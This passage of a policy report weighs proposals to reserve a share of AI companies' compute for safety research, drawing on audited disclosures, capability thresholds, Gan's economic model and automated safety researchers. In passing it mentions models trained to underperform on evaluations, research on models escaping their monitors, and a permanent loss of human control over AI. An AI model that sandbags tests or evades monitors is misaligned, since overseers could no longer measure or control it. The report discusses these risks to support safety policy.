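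Each report would also describe about 30 projects that the company had classified as something other than capability research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of that compute were really going to capability research, a sample of 30 would miss all of it about 4 percent of the time. If a twentieth were misclassified, one report would miss it 21 percent of the time, but the chance of six reports in a row missing it would be about 1 in 10,000. The sampling works only if readers can recognise capability research from a short description, which a company has a strong incentive to make vague.

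Finally, an outside auditor verifies the report. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it where misreporting carries a penalty. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later move the figures into financial disclosures or a dedicated law. They expect this to encourage internal checks too, since directors would want to be sure they weren't signing something false.

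Dean and Larsen illustrate the scheme with two sets of invented figures, the second for a company that has moved compute away from capability research:

| Use of compute (illustrative figures) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers and also producing training data | 2% | 1% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
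| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In this example, customers get most of the compute taken from capability research, and other research gets about a sixth. Dean and Larsen propose a cap on capability research but no minimum for safety research, so a company could give all the freed compute to customers and still comply. They estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI very rapidly improves AI, by about a year.

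The "other research" in the table covers any research that does little for capabilities, so it may not be safety research either, and a company could presumably include some product development. Lifland's version gives safety research its own category, which a minimum share would need. To protect speculative research, auditors would also have to separate it from the testing of current models within that category.

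Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough for a real slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. With stronger auditing, they think the error could be limited to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, auditors could check whether a company had cut capability research from 64 percent to 19 percent, but not whether it had met a 5 percent minimum for safety research, because the error could be larger than the reserved share. Dean and Larsen say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal, which they published quickly because they considered the matter urgent.

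### Where safety research ends and capability research begins

Westover and Sheffield wrote a definition of capability work for rules like these. They want reasonable experts to apply it consistently, companies to be unable to get around it by redescribing their projects, and restrictions on the work it covers to slow AI progress substantially. They note that classifying everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all three requirements. They prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies use the rest of their compute for safety research and customers.

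Doubtful projects would count as capability work. This is sensible for a cap on capability research, since one large project wrongly treated as harmless could defeat the cap, but it creates a problem for a minimum on safety research. Suppose a company has 30 units of research compute, of which 5 go to pure safety work, 10 to pure capability work and 15 to projects that advance both. Safety research gets 17 percent if only pure safety work counts, and 67 percent if the mixed projects count too. Whether the company meets a one-third minimum therefore depends on how the mixed projects are classified.

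A strict definition could also change which research the company does. If mixed projects counted only against the company, managers would have a reason to end them, including those that did a great deal for safety. A generous definition would let managers keep their existing research and count half of it as safety. A regulator could instead have companies report mixed work separately, so that a company with the figures above would disclose 17 percent for safety and another 50 percent for both. The minimum could then apply to the 17 percent alone, and the public could see if the company was moving projects between categories.

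### 25 percent at a capability threshold

Bengio and colleagues wanted some safety rules to take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), posted on the internet forum LessWrong on 19 November 2026, proposes a minimum share that works this way. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Companies would commit to giving safety research 25 percent of their compute by the time models reach 205 points, and more as models improve further. According to the post, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169.

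A rising share has an advantage over a constant one. The AI Futures Project admits that limiting capability research to a constant percentage gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, although time is more valuable later, when the risk is higher and AI can help more with safety research. But 205 points is late, since the AI Futures Project's forecasting model puts AI that beats top human experts at almost everything at about 210. The pseudonymous ptd accepts that 25 percent at that stage is not enough, but argues that companies might agree to it and that it would set a precedent for stricter rules.

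The 25 percent figure comes from nuclear power. According to ptd, safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30 percent of a nuclear plant's capital cost, and 25 is the midpoint. The comparison supports spending a lot on safety, but only weakly supports spending it on speculative research. The safety share of a plant's capital cost covers equipment that protects that plant, such as containment buildings and emergency cooling, and does not include research on reactors that nobody has designed yet. The equivalent at an AI company is monitoring, filters and security for current models.

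The nuclear figure also results from safety rules rather than a target share. Regulators require a plant to withstand certain accidents, and the owner pays whatever that costs. If an engineer found an equally safe design that cost half as much, the share would fall and the plant would still meet the rules. Under a 25 percent quota, an AI company that made the same kind of discovery would still have to use its full quota of chips.

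The threshold of 205 points comes from comparing the damage caused by AI attacks and nuclear accidents. The post puts the damage from Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident, at $700 billion, and the damage from the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion. It assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points, so damage would grow from $4.5 billion at 169 points to $700 billion at 205 points, after about 7.3 doublings.

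The threshold depends almost entirely on the assumption about how quickly danger doubles, which ptd calls heavily simplified and inaccurate. The assumption is based on an old relationship between the index and the length of tasks that models can complete, and longer tasks don't necessarily mean proportionally greater damage. If danger doubled every 10 points instead, the same calculation would give a threshold of about 242, well beyond the level at which AI beats the top experts. If it doubled every 4 points, the threshold would be 198.

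A company would also have some control over when it crossed the threshold. It could delay releasing a model or train one to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project would therefore let auditors see evaluations of internal models. It thinks they could detect deliberate underperformance by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and having AI auditors review the company's research.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that this loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A company could therefore make its models much more capable through reinforcement learning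 without reaching a threshold based on loss alone.

### Objections to a minimum share

Much safety research also improves capabilities, so a large safety minimum could speed up AI development. The AI Futures Project assumes in its estimates that the 25 percent of compute for safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent spent directly on them, doubling effective capability research from 5 to 10 percent. Publishing the results would stop one company from keeping the benefit to itself, but it would also let every other company use them, including those in China.

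If the rule is meant to slow AI development, safety research that also improves capabilities weakens it. If the rule is meant to stop managers from taking chips away from safety researchers, some benefit to capabilities does less harm, and may even give managers a reason to keep supporting the work. But Gan finds that this overlap is what makes a fixed commitment costly, so a regulator would want to measure it before raising the minimum.

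Companies could also describe capability research as safety research, or do some of it on computers outside the audit. Dean and Larsen worry most about these two kinds of evasion, partly because neither requires an outright lie. They suggest that each report state explicitly that the company is doing neither, which would make later denials harder. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, writes that limits on resources such as compute "seem fairly easy to game", though they are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on.

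In the simplest kind of relabelling, a company might honestly count monitoring as safety work. If it monitored 60 percent of its compute at the 20 percent overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring, the monitors would use another 12 percent, almost half of a 25 percent minimum for "safety". Dean and Larsen put misuse filters in a separate category from research. A minimum share would have to separate all monitoring in the same way, or a company could meet much of the minimum with work it needed to do anyway.

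Another objection is that a quota rewards companies for using chips rather than for learning anything. If a company raised safety's share of its compute from 4 to 25 percent overnight, each of its safety researchers would have about six times as many chips, and some of those chips would go to experiments that nobody had previously thought worth running. The company could also favour projects that need a lot of compute over projects that need less but have better prospects. Starting at 5 percent and raising the minimum gradually would give it time to hire people and develop automated researchers.

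Regulators could try to reward results instead. Under a safety-case system, a company has to convince outside assessors that a model is safe before it can proceed. Leicht would combine this requirement with limits on resources and on the speed of progress. But Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would have to rely on loose judgements under heavy pressure to approve, and could favour some companies over others, which would be harder to do with a count of chip-hours.

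Rewarding results would be especially difficult for speculative research. A safety case covers a model that a company has built or is about to build, so research on much later models would contribute little to it. The AI Futures Project considers a well-run system of risk assessments the ideal form of regulation, but accepts that such a system has this weakness. A minimum share funds speculative research without requiring results by a certain date. If the company has to publish the work, other researchers can at least judge its quality.

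Publication carries its own risks, since some safety findings are sensitive. A study of how a model could escape its monitors would help its authors' colleagues, but also anyone who wanted to help a model escape. Companies also have commercial secrets to protect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

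The AI Futures Project's rule relies on companies having to share whatever helps their rivals. If a company could withhold a finding because it would speed up other developers, it could do capability research on the reserved chips and keep the results to itself. The auditors would therefore have to make the final decision on what to withhold, as the project proposes. They might allow a company to withhold a method for escaping monitors, but not a cheaper way to train models.

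METR's arrangement with Anthropic shows how auditors could limit the damage from redactions. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and which of METR's conclusions depended on that evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew where they had to take METR's word. Auditors checking a minimum share for safety research could likewise report how many chip-hours went to research that they had allowed the company to withhold.

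### What one company could do now

A company acting alone could log and classify its compute use, publish the share that goes to each category every few weeks, and hire an auditor to check the figures. It could also reserve 5 percent of its compute for safety research that it publishes. This would put it at little competitive disadvantage, since AI companies already publish some of this research. If the company included the commitment in its SB 53 framework, California could penalise the company for breaking it.

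Anthropic has already done part of this by publishing its July figure. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026), it has also begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with employee-like access. Anthropic could also ask them to verify a minimum share.

The AI Futures Project doubts that companies will volunteer much information, because it isn't in their competitive interest. Amodei is more hopeful. He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. A verified share of compute could attract recruits and interest competitors in the same way. Jan Leike says that even OpenAI's unverified promise of 20 percent helped to keep staff, and researchers who remember what happened to that promise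 might well prefer an employer whose promise an auditor had checked.

Few companies would adopt the 70 and 25 percent minimums together unless their rivals did too, because only 5 percent of their compute would be left for capability research. The pair would therefore need a law or an agreement among the leading companies. Companies would also need common definitions and a common way to convert between chip types before anyone could compare their figures. Otherwise, one company's 10 percent might include mixed projects and monitoring that another left out of its 6 percent.

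A regulator could also do things that a hired auditor can't, such as choosing the auditors, so that a company couldn't replace a strict one, and demanding records from the cloud companies that rent out chips. According to the AI Futures Project, giving a US agency the power to compel audits might take an act of Congress. Amodei's five principles for AI legislation are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. They don't include a minimum share for safety research, so lawmakers who followed his outline would have to add one.

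## How large the share should be and where it should come from

Proposed minimum shares range from 5 percent of compute to a third of research budgets, and most are based on judgement. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to estimate what a larger share would achieve and what it would cost.

### How Gan's model works

Gan's model starts with 50 percent of a company's compute going to capability research (x), 5 percent to safety research (s) and 45 percent to customers (i). It covers the period from when AI can do all of the company's programming to when AI beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. With the starting shares, this period lasts 18 months, and the company's total compute doubles every six months.

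Capability, written F, rises from 0 to 1 over the period at a pace of φ(F)(xK)^ε, where K is the company's total compute and x is the share used for capability research. The factor φ(F) represents the help researchers get from their own models, which makes the same compute ten times as productive by the end. The exponent ε sets how strongly the pace responds to compute. Gan uses ε = 1/2, so the pace varies with the square root of compute. If the company halves x from 50 to 25 percent, the pace falls to about 71 percent of what it was, and the company finishes after 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1 months. The delay would be 7.5 months if total compute stayed constant, but it is shorter because the company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

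Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that lowers all later danger. The danger in any month is [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S), so all later danger halves whenever S rises by about 0.69. Here F is the capability level, h(F) is the danger of having models at that level for a month, and k(F) is the danger of each step up in capability, however fast the company takes it. Slower progress means more months at each level, which adds to the danger from h(F), but it also gives researchers more time to learn.

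Half of the learning in the model needs no reserved compute, because staff get it from work such as studying AI systems already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share, so raising the share from 5 to 14.8 percent speeds up learning by only 36 percent.

### What a larger share achieves

Gan starts from a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. In the model, a regulator can lower this probability by moving compute from customers to safety research, but has to limit what customers lose. In the main case, the limit is 11.5 percent of the value they would have received during the 18 months. Customers reach that limit when they lose 22 percent of their compute, because Gan assumes they give up their least valuable work first. Safety research's share of compute rises to 14.8 percent, and the probability of catastrophe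 falls to about 58 percent.

The regulator can reduce it to 51 percent at the same cost to customers by giving safety research its compute early. Safety research starts with more than a third of all compute, and its share falls to 5 percent by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. This schedule reduces an initial probability of 25 percent to 14 percent.

Early compute is worth more partly because knowledge gained in the first month protects the company for the other 17. Customers also lose less early on, when the company has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them. Gan assumes that a given share produces the same learning however many chips the company owns. If researchers learned more from more chips, this second advantage would shrink.

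The table shows how the share for safety research changes as customers give up more. These shares follow from Gan's formula for the value that customers lose.

| Value customers lose | Constant share for safety research | Probability of catastrophe, constant share | Probability of catastrophe, early compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 75% | – |
| 11.5% | 14.8% | 58% | 51% |
| 34.5% | 30.7% | 41% | 36% |
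| 69.1% | 45.7% | 31% | 30% |

With a constant share, adding 10 percentage points of safety compute lowers the probability by 17 points, but lowering it by another 17 takes 16 more points of compute. The model therefore doesn't give a single correct share, which depends on how much a regulator is willing to take from customers. Anthropic's 6 percent of research compute, or roughly 4 percent of its total compute, is close to Gan's starting point.

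### Customers or capability research

The regulator could also take the compute from capability research. Suppose safety research already has 14.8 percent and needs one more percentage point. Taking it from customers would give them less service for the rest of the period but wouldn't delay new models. If it came from capability research instead, the company would finish about three days later, and safety researchers would have slightly longer to learn before each new level of capability. A point taken from capability research therefore reduces danger by 25 percent more than one taken from customers.

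But the delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the chips that the company no longer needs once it finishes capability research. In Gan's main case, customers then get 95 percent of all compute, so the delay hurts them enough that taking compute for safety from customers does less harm than taking it from capability research. The reverse is true if customers would get less than 63.5 percent. That could happen if the company had built much of its hardware for training and couldn't easily use it to serve customers.

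The better source also depends on how the company divides its compute now. If capability research has more than 64 percent, taking one percentage point from it causes so little delay that it is the better source whatever happens afterwards. Anthropic's accounts show that paying customers took at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, leaving at least 73 percent for everything else. Gan concludes that extra safety compute at Anthropic should come from capability research. However, the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, and the same calculation for 2025 gives 62 percent, just below the cutoff. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research in 2025. The better source can therefore differ between companies and change within a year.

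The better source of chips also depends on how many the regulator asks for. Each further chip taken from customers hurts them more than the last, and once they have lost about 30 percent of the value, taking chips from capability research does less harm, even in Gan's main case.

### A share fixed in advance

A company that ring-fences compute has to choose the share before it knows how well safety research works. Gan tests how much this uncertainty matters with 13 versions of the model. In some, safety research is only a quarter or half as productive as expected. In others, its findings lose value as AI models become stronger, or the danger continues after the period ends.

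In the ten versions where safety work doesn't advance capability, choosing the share in advance raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points compared with the best constant share a fully informed regulator could have chosen. The productivity of safety research affects how much danger remains but not what customers lose, so the regulator can choose from the same shares in all ten versions. Uncertainty about whether the research will succeed is therefore a weak reason to put off a commitment.

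The result changes when safety work also advances capability. In one version, a chip used for safety research contributes a fifth as much to capability as a chip used for capability research. A share of 14.5 percent fixed in advance then leaves the probability at 58.7 percent, while an informed regulator could have reached 53.2 percent. The overlap itself does little harm, since the same share leaves the probability at 58.1 percent without it. An informed regulator could have done better because the overlap brings better models sooner, which makes up for some of the compute customers lose and leaves room for a larger safety share. A ring-fence that sets a minimum would at least let the company add more safety research once it discovered this.

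A constant share also gives up the benefit of early compute, which is nearly 7 percentage points in the main case. Changing the share once, at a planned point, recovers most of that benefit. The probability falls to 52 percent if safety research gets 25.8 percent of compute until capability has covered 30 percent of the distance, and 5 percent after that. Proposals that start with a low share and raise it as models improve reverse this order, although a trial before AI has automated programming would come before the period Gan considers.

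Even a share close to the best available can leave enormous danger. If safety research is a quarter as productive as expected, the fixed share lowers the probability only from 97.9 to 96.8 percent.

### Assumptions behind the probabilities

These probabilities rest on illustrative numbers and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example". The same example gives a 40 percent probability under strict safety rules. Gan treats that lower probability as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and uses it to calculate how productive safety research must be. If such a pause lowered the probability only to 50 percent, the probability under the early schedule would be 58 percent instead of 51. Gan also assumes in the main case that the danger ends when the period does.

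The model has one regulator and one company. It represents competition only through a rule that no new level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, and the company has no aims of its own. Real managers would also consider lost revenue and the risk of falling behind, so they might resist taking chips from capability research even when that is the cheaper option in the model.

Gan also assumes that safety researchers receive the compute they were promised, which OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly did not. If a company announced a share of 14.8 percent but delivered 5 percent, the probability in the main case would stay at 75 percent. Late delivery would also reduce the benefit, because the researchers would gain the knowledge after much of the danger had passed.

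### What society might spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Jones (2025), looks at spending by society as a whole. It begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response, mostly through reduced economic activity. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a mortality risk over the next decade.

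US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. But spending only makes sense to the extent that it reduces the risk. In his baseline, Jones assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction after ten years. He assumes that spending could eliminate at most half of this risk, and that spending a year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

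Because these inputs are guesses, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. The average justified spending was 8.1 percent of GDP a year. Spending at least 1 percent was justified in about two thirds of the runs, even with no value placed on future generations, but in a third of the runs no spending was justified.

A simple test shows why the best amount is sometimes zero. Spending is worthwhile when the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the fraction of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5), the number of years (10), and the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, in years of GDP (0.6). With these values, the product is 3. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount would be zero. The case for a large budget therefore depends heavily on how effective safety work is, which nobody has measured.

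*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, finds that society should be willing to pay at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even if the risk is as low as the AI pioneer Yann LeCun thinks. That figure is for removing the risk completely, which no research programme can guarantee.

One percent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, nearly six times what OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. Jones's estimate therefore supports far more total spending, but it doesn't show what share of one company's chips should go to safety research. His figure covers anything that reduces the risk, including measures against people who misuse AI. He ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs to pay for safety research. Grants funded by such a tax would have the same strengths and weaknesses as the OpenAI Foundation's.

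### Chips, people or ideas

Extra compute helps only if safety researchers can use it. Google DeepMind's safety team has substantial compute, but wrote in the recruitment post *AGI safety and alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* that "by far our biggest resource bottleneck is people". A team that is recruiting has a reason to say this, but Rohin Shah, who leads the team's work, gave a similar account in a June 2026 interview summarised by Wiblin. He said the team now lacked people to implement ideas more than it lacked ideas, because a safety feature in Gemini has to fit with hundreds of other constraints. This calls for more software engineers. His account describes operational safety better than speculative research, which doesn't have to fit into a product.

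Much safety research also needs little compute. In an April 2025 comment on the forum post *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment*, Josh You could not think of any safety experiment that approached the scale of training a frontier model. But researchers who can't get many chips choose projects that don't need them, so the small size of current experiments doesn't show that larger ones would be useless. OpenAI's Superalignment team asked for more compute than it got. The AI Futures Project notes that some kinds of safety research need a lot of compute, either for experiments in advance or for better monitoring of models in use.

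Where the compute should come from depends partly on whether people are the scarce input. In a version of Gan's model where nine tenths of safety learning needs no reserved compute, researchers learn little from extra chips, but slowing capability research still gives them more time. In that version, taking compute from capability research therefore sacrifices less than taking it from customers, however many chips customers get afterwards.

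Compute is starting to substitute for staff, because AI agents can do some safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), an agent that did safety research cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, although the humans couldn't test and improve their ideas as the agents could. In an earlier demonstration by Anthropic, nine agents used about $18,000 of compute to close 97 percent of a performance gap on a safety research task, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Two people closed 23 percent in a week, which would have cost $12,000 at $150 an hour and 40 hours each.

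Both projects had a measurable goal, which speculative research often lacks, and in the first one people still chose or built the tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, warns that many alignment tasks are hard to supervise, so agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if they weren't trying to deceive anyone. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, disputes that alignment research will speed up in step with AI capabilities.

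Choosing among ideas may be harder than producing them. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a study of AI research in general, compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, but two participants thought the main difficulty with ideas would be telling good ones from bad. The forum post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that automation will speed up most capability research before most safety research. If so, capability researchers could make good use of extra chips sooner, and managers would have another reason to give them the chips.

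A larger quota of chips could produce more research than people can check. Suppose ten safety researchers can each check four results a week, and their agents produce a total of 40. If the company doubles the agents' compute and they produce 80, half the results will go unchecked unless the company also hires more researchers or finds a reliable way to automate the checking. A ring-fence for automated safety research would have to reserve both chips and the time of people who can judge the results.
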